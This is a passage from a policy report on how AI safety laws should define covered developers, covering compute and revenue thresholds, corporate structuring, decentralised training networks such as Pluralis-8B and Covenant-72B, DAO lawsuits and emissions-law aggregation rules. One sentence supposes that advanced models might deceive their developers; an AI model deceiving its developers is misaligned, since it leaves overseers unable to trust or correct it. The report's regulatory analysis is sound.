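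The sponsors intend the bill to override the related parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced on July 23 and referred to two House committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its current session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

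### Anthropic's lower compute threshold

Anthropic published its own proposal in June. According to Quartz (2026), it would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by companies that earn over $500 million in AI-related revenue or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a company that spends billions on AI but sells nothing. The revenue test would exclude an ordinary retailer because it counts only AI-related revenue, but someone would have to decide how much of a search engine's advertising income comes from AI.

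Anthropic then drafted a bill from the proposal and shared it with congressional offices, and Politico published a leaked copy on October 16. The next day, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks repeated the objection on November 30. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that the threshold is about a hundredth of the compute of leading models and that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

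Anthropic's answer relies on the company threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. Cesar Fernandez, who leads its work with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED replied that a handful of promising start-ups might soon meet it, given the billions of dollars it now takes to develop a competitive frontier model.

Sacks's objection would be strong against a law that used 10²⁵ FLOP alone, but it is much weaker against one that covers only companies that also have high AI revenue or spending. A start-up that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, earns $30 million and spends $200 million would be exempt. The word "eventually" in the objection still has some force, because fixed dollar thresholds will cover more companies as the industry grows. Congress could index the thresholds or let regulators raise them, as the FRONTIER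 Act would.

A company threshold also makes a lower compute threshold less burdensome. If small firms are exempt, reducing the model threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP mainly covers more models from large developers, including the kind of efficient frontier models that SB 53 misses.

Safety advocates mostly criticized the leaked draft's powers, not its coverage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that outside evaluators could certify themselves and that the government would have to persuade a court before blocking a dangerous model. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Those provisions largely set duties for a developer's activity as a whole.

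Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft was for discussion and that the company would revise it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the promised changes concern the parts that would override state laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, again asked Congress for federal rules in a letter on November 30, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

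### Four ways to divide a developer

Companies are easier to divide than training runs in one respect, because a company can create a subsidiary without moving any chips. The table applies three company thresholds to four arrangements. In each arrangement, one company has trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP on its own, and the annual figures have stayed the same for three years.

| Arrangement | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | SB 53, large developer | FRONTIER Act, large developer |
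|---|---|---|---|
| Three affiliates spend $400 million each, and the group earns $600 million | Not covered, because each spends under $1 billion | Covered | Covered |
| A lab spun off from a large group spends $600 million and earns $100 million | Not covered | Not covered, once the former parent's revenue stops counting | Covered |
| A joint venture spends $1.5 billion and earns nothing, and its two equal owners earn $300 million each | Covered | Covered only if both owners are affiliates | Covered if either owner is an affiliate |
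| A lab spends $300 million, earns $200 million and receives computing worth $900 million from a cloud partner for non-voting shares | Covered only if the computing counts as the lab's spending | Not covered, unless the partner is an affiliate | Covered only if enough of the computing counts as the lab's spending |

The three affiliates spend $1.2 billion between them, but the sample text refers to a single "individual or entity" and has no rule for adding their spending together. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both add affiliates' money together when deciding whether a developer is large, but they place the resulting duties only on the company that trained the model. If another affiliate stores the secret training methods or employs the security staff, it has no direct duties. A law could require the developer to make sure its affiliates follow the same safety framework, or it could place the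 duties on the parent company.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate may also contain a drafting error. It refers to control "through an intermediary", so a literal reading would exclude a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. California's definition includes both direct and indirect control.

SB 53 adds up affiliates' revenue but doesn't expressly add up their training compute. One subsidiary might pretrain a model with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and another might then use 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it further with reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. If the first subsidiary's compute doesn't count toward the second's total, neither is a frontier developer, and the group's revenue doesn't matter. The FRONTIER Act copies most of this wording and could have the same gap. Applying the affiliate rule to compute as well would close the gap but wouldn't settle the harder dispute over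 unrelated companies.

A spin-off creates a second problem if the new company receives a finished model. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. The old company did the training, but the new one only acquired the parameters. A court might treat the new company as the old one's successor, but a clause transferring the duties along with the model would be more reliable.

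Whether the owners of a joint venture are its affiliates depends on what "control" means. Two equal owners would both have control if it required only a quarter of the votes, but neither would if it required more than half. The FRONTIER Act's definitions section uses the word without defining it.

### Tests of corporate control

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect existing law to prevent most evasion. They cite techniques that courts and regulators use to look past the formal boundaries between companies, and argue that these should work especially well for frontier AI because the field has so few companies that a sham would be obvious. Some of these techniques would be much more useful than others.

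**Veil piercing** lets a court hold the people or companies behind a corporation responsible for its debts, usually because they have misused the corporate form. The Carnegie paper cites *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, which New York's highest court decided in 1966. The owner of a taxi fleet had divided it among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The court refused to hold the owner personally liable on the facts alleged, though it accepted that a larger corporate group could be responsible for one of its companies. A regulator couldn't assume that a court would treat several AI companies as one just because someone had divided a business among them.

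**Substantive consolidation** combines the assets and debts of related companies in a bankruptcy. The paper's example is the *Owens Corning* case of 2005, in which a federal appeals court rejected consolidation and treated it as a last resort. Like veil piercing, it usually applies after something has gone wrong, but a safety law has to determine who is covered before then.

**The integrated enterprise test** from labour law is a much closer match. Its criteria are whether nominally separate businesses share operations, management, control of labour relations and ownership. In the 1965 case that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, the US Supreme Court treated a group of radio stations as one employer, so their combined revenue met the federal labour board's threshold for taking a case. Adapting the test to AI could mean replacing labour relations with control over training, and checking whether the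 companies share chips, researchers, model parameters and decisions about release.

**Common control tests** in banking law set out in advance when one company controls another. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a company controls a bank if it has at least 25% of any class of voting shares, controls the election of most directors, or has what the Federal Reserve determines to be a controlling influence over management or policies. The fixed percentage gives companies a clear answer in most cases, and the last condition lets officials deal with arrangements designed to stay just below 25%. Under the 25% rule, both equal owners of the joint venture would be affiliates. If five companies owned 20% each, officials would need evidence of controlling influence.

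The last two approaches suit a threshold better than the first two because they determine which businesses to count together. Legislators could write such a test into an AI law instead of leaving courts to adapt doctrines they apply sparingly. Without such a test, the paper's sample text might not cover the three affiliates.

### Contracts without ownership

Contracts can give one company great influence over another without it owning any shares. A cloud partner might supply nearly all of a lab's chips, have the exclusive right to sell its models and receive a share of its revenue. The lab couldn't easily continue without the partner, but under a voting-share test the two are unrelated. They might count as one company under the integrated enterprise test if they also shared staff and management, although the lack of common ownership would weigh against that. A regulator with power to find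 a "controlling influence" would have a better chance of treating them as related.

Company A is a more ordinary case. It rents two sites from a cloud provider and builds on Company B's open-weight model, and nothing suggests that any of the three controls another. The same seems to be true of Composer 2, where the public arrangements were commercial agreements between Cursor and its suppliers. An ownership test would correctly treat these companies as separate, but it would leave out most of the cooperation that makes spread-out training possible.

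Treating every major supplier as an affiliate would go too far. Any customer of a cloud provider with $100 billion in revenue would count as a large developer under SB 53 if it had trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, even if it earned almost nothing. A narrower rule could count the market value of the computing that a partner supplies for training, whoever pays for it, and ignore the partner's other business. The lab in the table would then have $1.2 billion in annual AI spending and exceed the $1 billion threshold. The partner wouldn't take on the developer's duties, although it might have to report how much computing it supplied.

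Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for a rule of this kind, since their conclusion refers to "related entities acting in concert" as well as single companies. A law would need to define that phrase. Joint decisions about what to train and when to release it would be good evidence of acting in concert, while a standard rental agreement would not.

### Dangerous models from small developers

A company threshold can exempt a dangerous model because its developer is small. Ball and Ramakrishnan take this objection more seriously than the one about accounting tricks. They consider a future in which models well behind the frontier can help people make biological weapons. That future is easier to imagine because a small company could distil a leading model or remove an open-weight model's safeguards while spending far less than $1 billion.

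They reply that regulating large developers would still be necessary, even if it were no longer enough. The most advanced models might deceive their developers in ways that weaker ones can't, or increase the risk from biological weapons by doing more of the work themselves. Officials would need to learn about those dangers from the companies that encounter them first. If the smaller developers of risky models were few enough, a second entity-based law with different thresholds might cover them.

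They doubt that the number would stay small for long in such a world. Strict limits on who may own or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close international cooperation. They put more weight on protecting critical infrastructure and expect frontier models to help defend it. They admit to having no very good answer on how to regulate the remaining risks.

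This reply justifies supervising large developers but not exempting everyone else. Some duties are cheap enough for a small company, and some matter most at a particular moment. For instance, before releasing a model's parameters, a developer could have to test whether the model gives substantial help with biological weapons, whatever the company's revenue. That duty would have to depend on something about the model, such as its training compute, its descent from a more capable model or an early test result. Annual audits and continuous outside assessment could still apply only to companies with the money and staff to support them.

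## Who is responsible when no single company runs the training?

A duty to test a model before release needs someone to carry it out. Decentralised training projects use machines from many owners and aim for a network that nobody controls, but they are still some way from that. In the best-documented runs, one organisation wrote the software, chose the model and its data, and kept the results, so a law could treat it much like any other developer. Responsibility would be harder to assign in a future network whose founders have stepped back. American courts have allowed lawsuits against such networks and the investors who help govern them, but the courts' reasoning does not apply well to someone who only lends a graphics card.

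### Who did what in Pluralis-8B

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, over 40 days in May and June 2026. Outside contributors supplied 330 machines. The company's training software, also called Agora, divides a model into consecutive stages (seven for Pluralis-8B), and every piece of text passes through all of them. A "worker" is a machine that holds one stage. "Trainers" feed text to the workers and carry results from stage to stage, and the "Authorizer" service decides which machines may join.

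The table compares this run with Covenant-72B, which was larger and more open.

| Role | Pluralis-8B | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the training software | Pluralis | Covenant AI, using the Bittensor blockchain |
| Chooses the design and data | Pluralis | Covenant AI |
| Admits contributors | Pluralis, through the Authorizer | Anyone may submit updates, and a validator picks up to 20 per round |
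| Supplies machines | Pluralis and outside contributors | Participants, with at least eight high-end chips expected from each |
| Rewards contributors | Pluralis, with a score and public ranking | Bittensor, with tokens |
| Holds the parameters | Pluralis holds every stage, each contributor's machine only one | Every participant holds a full copy |
| Decides on release | Pluralis | Covenant AI, which published the model under an open licence |

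Avraham and colleagues call their run "permissionless", meaning that anyone with a suitable machine could join without personal approval. But the Authorizer allowed only about 60 outside machines at a time and admitted 208 of the 612 applicants, counted by internet address. It checked each machine's memory and connection, confirmed that the machine was running unmodified software, and assigned it to a stage. It then issued the machine a short-lived digital credential that it needed to connect to other machines. Pluralis could expel a contributor by not renewing the credential.

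Pluralis also kept control of the parts of the run that everything else depended on. Contributors could join only the five middle stages. Pluralis ran every machine in the first and last stages, which made up about 30% of the total computing power in one stable period. It also ran four machines in each middle stage, and only its machines averaged the workers' parameters.

The paper states that no single party ever possesses the full model. That is true of the contributors, but Pluralis had machines in every stage, so it held all the pieces. Elsewhere the paper acknowledges that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

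### Is any network fully decentralised yet?

Kryś and colleagues found no fully decentralised training protocol in 2025, and the leading projects haven't produced one since. Pluralis has since made one part of its system less centralised and another part more so. According to Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?*, the company tested a new design on a 13-billion-parameter model in September 2026. Workers now pass results directly to one another, without trainers in between. But participating machines used to store the records that let them find each other, and a central service now stores those records instead. According to Pluralis Research's *Training Architecture*, this service runs on infrastructure that the company owns.

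Covenant-72B has the best claim to be decentralised. Lidin and colleagues could report only a minimum number of participants, because the blockchain identities they counted can pass from one participant to another. But the organisers directed the training, and participants had to upload their updates to storage provided by a single company, Cloudflare. Cloudflare could have disrupted the run.

Using a blockchain doesn't settle who is in charge. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control of the three-person group that manages network upgrades. Dare also alleged that Steeves had suspended rewards to Covenant's projects. Steeves denied having the power to suspend rewards, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies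 suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

A regulator would have to resolve the same dispute before deciding whom to hold responsible. Records of who holds the signing keys and who made past changes would be better evidence than either side's description of the network.

### What each candidate knows and can stop

**The coordinator** is the strongest candidate. Pluralis's monitoring services recorded which machines were present, how much text they had processed and how many operations they had contributed. The company could therefore report a total of 3.08 × 10²² FLOP, which no cloud provider hosting one part of a run could have calculated. It could also have halted training by switching off its machines in the first or last stage. Pluralis could do both even though it couldn't log in to contributors' machines.

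**A token issuer or foundation** has less direct power. It may be able to change the network's software or cut off rewards. That would give participants a reason to leave, but it wouldn't stop those willing to work unpaid. It may also know little about any particular model, since Bittensor supports many kinds of AI project. A duty to identify each project's coordinator, and to stop payments when a court orders it, would fit this role better than a duty to test every model. A foundation that also directs training or publishes the model should have the duties of those roles too.

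**Large contributors** know about their own chips but can rarely stop a run. The organisers of Covenant-72B kept more participants active than they needed, an average of 24.4 per round, so that others could quickly replace anyone who left. Each participant held the whole model, though, which is a good reason to require all of them to secure it if it is dangerous.

Requiring contributors to report becomes impractical as their number grows. If 1,000 contributors split a 10²⁶ FLOP training run equally, each would supply 10²³ FLOP, which 29 of the chips used in the earlier examples could supply in 100 days. A reporting threshold low enough to catch these contributors would also catch many university laboratories doing unrelated work.

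**Individual contributors** know and control the least. To join, they provide a Hugging Face access token and, optionally, an email address, according to Pluralis Research's *Running Agora*. They can stop their own machine with a keystroke, but they can't stop the run. About two-thirds of the way through the Pluralis-8B run, a large group of contributors left at once, and the model's error rate recovered within a few thousand steps without any intervention. Penalising individuals for taking part would therefore scare off volunteers without giving the authorities much control. It would be more reasonable to penalise someone who deliberately corrupts the model or keeps contributing after a court has publicly ordered the run to stop.

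**Whoever releases or hosts the model** becomes involved later. The publisher can test a model before release, and a website can take down its copy, but neither can recall copies already downloaded. In a run like Covenant-72B, any participant could also publish the model without the coordinator's consent.

Pluralis Research's *A Third Path* proposes models that no participant can obtain in full, so that contributors can own a share of a model and earn money from its use. *Unextractable Protocol Models* describes a method that regularly transforms the pieces held by different participants, so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together. If the method works, it would make theft and unauthorised release much harder. But a regulator couldn't seize a copy for testing either, and would need access through whoever operates the service that connects users to the network.

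### How European rules treat joint projects

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the coordinator is usually the provider when a collaboration or consortium develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Depending on the facts, the collaboration itself may be the provider instead. A website doesn't become the provider merely because a developer uploads a model to it.

Under this approach, Pluralis and Covenant AI would be the obvious providers of their models. At the indicative threshold of 10²³ FLOP, Covenant-72B would probably count as a general-purpose model and Pluralis-8B would probably not. Both are far below the threshold for systemic risk.

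The Act also has an open-source exemption for providers that publish a model's parameters, along with information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk or to models the provider monetises.

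Covenant-72B's Apache licence appears to meet the licensing condition. Its contributors earned tokens for training the model, but this shouldn't count as monetisation by itself because the tokens aren't a charge for using the model. A model that nobody can extract would fall outside the exemption because its parameters wouldn't be public.

The guidelines don't specify who is responsible when a network has no coordinator. The Act's definition of a provider includes an "other body" as well as people and companies. That term might cover an informal group, but officials would still need someone to contact. Under another rule in the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from a model's distribution, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider. As a fallback, a law could similarly put duties on the first company to sell a product based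 on a model with no identifiable coordinator, but those duties would start only after training had ended.

### The Ooki and Lido cases

In two finance cases, courts have already dealt with networks that had no conventional owner. Both cases concerned decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), in which holders of a digital token vote on decisions and software carries out many of them.

The Ooki DAO offered leveraged trading in digital assets. Its founders first ran the business through a company, then transferred control to token-holders in 2021 and told the community that this would protect it from enforcement. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued the DAO for operating illegally.

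In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, a federal court in California held in December 2022 that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, a group of people who act under a common name for a common purpose. The court also accepted that the CFTC had properly notified the DAO through the help chat and forum on its website and by serving the founders as token-holders. Crypto industry groups opposed the CFTC on these points as outside advisers to the court, but the DAO itself never appeared.

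The court therefore entered a default judgment in June 2023, accepting the CFTC's factual claims without a trial. It fined the DAO $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered the website taken down, including by the companies that hosted it. The judgment was against the DAO as an entity and did not decide what individual token-holders owed.

*Samuels v. Lido DAO* went further towards individual responsibility. Lido lets people earn rewards for helping to secure the Ethereum blockchain. Andrew Samuels, who had lost money on Lido's tokens, sued the DAO and four of its investors, arguing that the tokens were unregistered securities.

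In November 2024, another judge of the same court ruled that Samuels had alleged facts that could make Lido a general partnership. Under California law, a partnership exists when two or more people run a business for profit as co-owners, whether or not they mean to form one. The judge let the claims proceed against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, three investment firms that had allegedly helped run Lido, but dismissed the claims against a fourth, Robot Ventures, because the complaint didn't allege enough involvement. Because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true, the ruling didn't establish that any of the firms was liable.

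Neither decision binds other courts, but both make it harder to argue that a network is beyond the law because it never formed a company. Under the reasoning in *Ooki*, an AI training network with a common name and purpose could be an unincorporated association. The court's order to web hosts shows how a judgment can have some effect even when nobody answers for the network, although removing a website does not affect models already downloaded.

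The reasoning applies much less well to people who lend computing power. The Lido ruling depended on who helped to run the business, and contributors to Pluralis-8B had no vote on its design, data or release. They closely resemble Lido's node operators, who supply the machines that do the work on Ethereum. Samuels didn't sue the node operators, so the court had no reason to decide whether they were partners.

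Payment alone wouldn't normally make a contributor a partner either. Under California's partnership law, someone who receives a share of profits is presumed to be a partner, unless the share is paid as rent or for services. A person who earns tokens for providing computing power looks more like a supplier. A volunteer network that isn't run for profit wouldn't be a partnership.

Partial ownership of the model, which Pluralis hopes to offer, would weaken that defence. Contributors who co-owned the model, shared its income and voted on its use would look much more like partners. Each partner can generally be liable for all of a partnership's debts, so the owner of a single graphics card could in theory face a claim for the whole amount. A law could avoid this by limiting duties to people who direct the model's training or release. Another option is registration. Wyoming has let DAOs register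 as limited liability companies since 2021, which protects their members and gives the authorities a legal entity to deal with.

### Should these networks be regulated at all?

Supporters of regulation worry mainly about losing oversight. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the ability to physically detect frontier training could erode within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. Epoch AI concludes more narrowly that rules enforced through large datacenters can't cover models that developers are able to train elsewhere through decentralised projects.

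Such networks might also be impossible to shut down. Kryś and colleagues point out that even after an open-weight model is released, running it at scale still takes specialised chips, which are mostly in datacenters that governments can find. A network that both trained and ran models on its members' machines could remove that point of control. Some developers aim to make training resistant to shutdown. Pluralis Research's *Overview* says that if a government revoked cloud contracts at short notice, training should slow down instead of stopping. The same page says Agora has no defences yet against participants who join to disrupt training.

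The first argument against burdening these networks is that AI development is concentrated in a few companies. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that if training can be divided into tasks small enough for consumer machines, networks of smaller actors could build capable models without centralised infrastructure. Kryś and colleagues add that collectively owned models could help people and countries avoid depending on a few suppliers. Someone who fears abuse of power by governments or large companies may see the lack of an off switch as protection.

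Another possible benefit is access to sensitive data. Hospitals or carmakers may be unwilling to send sensitive records to an AI company, but they could train a shared model on their own machines and send out only parameter updates. Kryś and colleagues think this could be an advantage over centralised training and could help countries cooperate without moving data across borders.

The projects so far provide little evidence for most of these benefits. Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B used public web text, so neither tested training on private data. Access was also limited. Covenant-72B's participants needed expensive datacenter chips. Pluralis accepted consumer graphics cards, but the median contributor's machine had 504 gigabytes of RAM, far more than a typical home computer. Although many people supplied machines, the coordinators made most of the important decisions.

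The dangers are also mostly in the future, since Covenant-72B fell far short of California's threshold. Kryś and colleagues suggest judging decentralised AI by the risk it adds to what is already available, and say governments may not need to intervene if it stays well behind the frontier and defences improve. That is a good reason to leave small projects alone, but not to exempt a network that reaches the compute threshold set for companies. Regulators could require such a network to name a responsible coordinator before training starts, while its founders still control the software and the choice of data.

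Honest projects could comply fairly easily, because they already have someone in that position. A group determined to avoid the law would not register, so the authorities would have to pursue its organisers, large contributors and hosts separately. A registration rule would still help the authorities, because anyone supplying many chips could check whether a run was registered and would have less excuse for joining one that wasn't.

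## How did emissions law decide what counts as one source?

Air pollution regulators have dealt for decades with activities split across many units. A factory can have dozens of boilers and a gas company can have a hundred wells, and owners can often choose between one large unit and several small ones. European law adds up the fuel-burning equipment at a site. American law also considers who controls the equipment and which industry it belongs to. After a long dispute, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) settled on distance as the main test of whether separate properties are "adjacent". An AI law could borrow several of these methods for combining units, but not their dependence on location.

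### The European installation

The EU Emissions Trading System limits total greenhouse gas emissions from power plants, factories and some transport. Operators must hand over one allowance for each tonne they emit, and they can trade allowances with one another. The covered sectors have cut emissions by more than 50% since 2005, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

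The European Union's *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2024) regulates factories and power plants by "installation". An installation is a stationary technical unit where a listed activity takes place, plus any directly associated activities that are technically connected to it on the same site and could affect emissions. The duty-holder is the operator, whoever operates or controls the installation. National law can also give that role to someone with "decisive economic power" over how it runs.

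Burning fuel is a listed activity if the installation's total rated thermal input exceeds 20 megawatts. Thermal input is the rate at which equipment can take in energy as fuel, so it is higher than the electricity or useful heat that comes out. Annex I of the directive contains the aggregation rule:

counted capacity = sum of the thermal inputs of all units of at least 3 megawatts

Suppose a factory has boilers of 9, 8, 4 and 2 megawatts. The first three add up to 21, so the installation is in the system. The smallest boiler doesn't count towards the threshold, but once an installation exceeds the threshold, its permit must include every fuel-burning unit, so the operator also needs allowances for the 2-megawatt boiler.

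The same 23 megawatts can lead to a different result if the owner arranges them differently:

| Arrangement | Counted capacity | In the system? |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 4 and 2 at one site | 21 | Yes |
| 9, 8, 2, 2 and 2 at one site | 17 | No |
| 9 and 8 at one site, 4 and 2 at a separate one | 17 and 4 | No |

The second arrangement is a form of structuring that changes neither location nor ownership. techUK's *Inclusion criteria for Phase III of EU ETS*, a trade body's notes from when Britain was still in the system, applies the rule to datacenters' backup generators. A site with seven 3.01-megawatt generators needs a permit, but a site with six doesn't. A site with 100 generators just under 3 megawatts is also exempt, and in theory a site with 1,000 would be too. The exclusion saves officials from counting every small heater, but it doesn't limit the total capacity a site can exclude. Legislators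 could fix this by ignoring small units only until their combined capacity reached a set amount, such as 5 megawatts.

The threshold depends on how much fuel a site's equipment could burn, while the number of allowances depends on what the site actually emits. Capacity is easy to check in advance, but a threshold based on it also covers some sites that emit very little. In techUK's example, a large datacenter that ran its generators only for testing emitted about 150 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year. The allowances would have cost about £370 at the low prices of the time, while techUK estimated administrative fees at close to £10,000.

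Control of the equipment can also change the number of installations. According to techUK, if one company owns a site and leases four units to operators who each run their own backup power, officials would most likely count four installations. If four companies own the units but lease them all to one operator, officials would most likely count one. A company with several sites needs a permit for each. *Access to current permits*, from Ireland's EPA, lists Amazon's Dublin datacenters as separate installations, although the same Amazon subsidiary operates them. Two sites with 15 megawatts each would both be exempt, even if their owner coordinated them closely.

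The 20- and 3-megawatt figures come from the consolidated text of March 2024. A 2023 amendment kept them but ended a separate exclusion for individual units that burned only biomass. In July 2026, the Commission proposed broader changes to the system, which are still under negotiation. HSF Kramer's *EU ETS review* (2026) lists the gradual inclusion of municipal waste incinerators from 2031 among the main changes, but it lists no change to how officials add up units.

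### The American three-part test

The US Clean Air Act requires permits for "major" sources of pollution, which for many purposes means those that could emit at least 100 tons of a pollutant a year. In 1979 a federal appeals court told EPA to keep its definition of a source close to the ordinary idea of a plant. EPA responded with a test in 1980 that treats polluting activities as one source only if they meet all three of these conditions:

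- They belong to the same industrial grouping, which normally means that the first two digits of their standard industry code match.
- They are on "contiguous or adjacent" properties.
- The same person controls them, or they are under common control.

A steelworks and a dairy next to each other would be two sources even if they had the same owner, because they belong to different industries. Two neighbouring steelworks would also be two sources if their owners were unrelated.

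Common control can exist without common ownership. In a 2018 letter about a Pennsylvania landfill and a neighbouring energy company, EPA said that one business controls another if it can dictate decisions that could affect whether pollution rules apply to the other business or whether that business complies with them. Buying most of a neighbour's output isn't enough by itself. This test is narrower than asking whether one business depends on another. Applied to AI, it would cover a partner that can block a model's release but not a cloud provider that only rents out chips.

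Company A's four sites would meet two of the three conditions. They do the same work, and Company A directs the training at all of them, including the two it rents. They would still count as four sources because they are far apart.

### Gas wells and the meaning of "adjacent"

Summit Petroleum operated a plant in Michigan that removed sulphur compounds from natural gas, along with about 100 wells that supplied it. Morgan Lewis' *Aggregation of Emissions Units for Purposes of Defining “Major” Sources* describes wells spread across about 43 square miles, up to eight miles from the plant. The plant and wells shared no boundaries, and pipelines carried the gas between them. Some sites also had flares to burn off gas, the closest about half a mile from the plant.

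According to Justia's summary of *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. U.S. Envtl. Prot. Agency* (2012), Summit's plant alone could emit just under 100 tons of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides a year. Each well and flare could emit less than that. Whether Summit needed a major-source permit therefore depended on whether EPA added their emissions to the plant's.

Nobody disputed that Summit controlled all the facilities or that they belonged to the same industry. EPA concluded that they were also adjacent because they worked together to make one product. In a 2007 memo, EPA had told permitting officials to focus on distance when judging oil and gas sites, but it withdrew the memo in 2009, not long before the Summit decision, and went back to weighing all three conditions case by case.

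In *Summit Petroleum Corporation v. EPA* (2012), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, rejected EPA's reading by two votes to one. The majority held that "adjacent" refers to physical distance, so a working relationship can't make distant properties adjacent. It sent the case back for EPA to decide whether the facilities were close enough to be adjacent in the ordinary sense. The dissenting judge argued that the relationship between facilities provides context for judging whether they are close enough. According to V&E Shale Insights (2012), the dissent also pointed out that EPA could still reach the same result based on distance.

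*Sixth Circuit Pushes Back on Oil and Gas Aggregation under CAA* (Bumpers and Williams, 2013) reports that EPA did not intend to follow the Sixth Circuit's decision outside the four states in that court's region. Another appeals court struck down this policy in 2014 because EPA's own regulations required the agency to treat regions consistently. In 2016, EPA revised those regulations to allow regional differences that result from court decisions.

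In the same year, EPA defined "adjacent" for onshore oil and gas production. Equipment on separate sites is adjacent only if the sites are within a quarter of a mile of each other and share equipment. Summit's closest flare, half a mile away, would be too far away to qualify. In 2019 EPA told officials to judge adjacency in other industries by physical proximity alone, so a dedicated pipeline between two distant plants doesn't make them one source.

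Under the quarter-mile rule, companies can tell before they build whether their equipment will count as one source, which they couldn't do under the case-by-case approach. They can also tell exactly how far apart to put their equipment to stay below a threshold. The location of the gas and the cost of pipelines limit how far apart gas companies can put it, but developers who use low-communication training have much more freedom to choose their sites.

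### The bubble

The American test also affects how officials treat changes at an existing plant. Suppose a plant in an area with poor air quality installs a new boiler that emits 120 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and closes old equipment that emitted 110 tons. If each boiler is a separate source, the plant has added a new major source and needs a strict permit. If the entire plant is one source, its emissions have risen by 10 tons, less than the 40-ton increase that usually counts as significant.

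The second approach is called the "bubble" because it treats the plant as if it were under a dome with a single opening. In 1981, EPA let states use it for plants in areas that failed national air standards. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the rule. It argued that Congress had wanted new equipment in those areas to meet strict standards so that the air would improve, and that the bubble would let companies avoid those standards.

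In *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the rule. It found that Congress had not settled what "source" meant here and that EPA's reading was a reasonable way to balance cleaner air against economic growth. In 2024, the Court abandoned *Chevron*'s broader principle of deferring to agencies but said the decision's holding on the Clean Air Act still stood.

A larger unit doesn't always mean stricter regulation. Counting several boilers as one source makes a plant more likely to exceed a limit on total size. But if the rule applies only to increases in emissions, the owner can offset increases from some boilers with reductions from others. Similarly, under Europe's one-third rule for modified AI models, the more compute the original model used, the more a company can add before it becomes a new provider.

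Offsetting makes little sense for model safety. For some pollutants, a ton removed from one chimney can make up for a ton added at another, but retiring one dangerous model does nothing to prevent harm from a second one.

### Separate projects that count as one

An owner can also divide an expansion over time. If an increase counts as significant at 40 tons, a company that wants to add 90 tons could present the work as three projects of 30 tons each. EPA therefore combines nominally separate projects when they are "substantially related", technically or economically. It adopted this interpretation in 2009, suspended it the same year and brought it back in 2018.

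Timing alone doesn't make projects related. Two otherwise unrelated repairs done in the same month are separate projects, but a new furnace and the conveyor built to feed it count as one project even if their construction starts a year apart. When at least three years have passed between projects, officials may presume they are not substantially related.

This approach works well for AI training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, stops, and later trains it with another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, calling this a new project. The second project starts from the first one's parameters, which is a clear technical relationship, so the two would be counted together, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Two models that the same developer trained separately from scratch would not be combined just because they were trained in the same month.

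The three-year presumption would also be harder to exploit in AI than in heavy industry. A factory owner can often wait three years to expand. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs had been growing fivefold a year. If that continued, they would be 125 times larger after a developer's three-year wait. But EPA's policy combines projects at a single source, so it can't readily be applied to three unrelated companies that modify a model one after another.

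### Turbines at an AI datacenter

Officials also have to establish that the permit rules cover a piece of equipment before they can add up its emissions. A lawsuit over gas turbines for xAI's Colossus 2 datacenter raises that issue. *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026) reports that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and its Mississippi branch sued in April 2026. They allege that xAI and a subsidiary built and operated 27 turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, without the necessary air permits.

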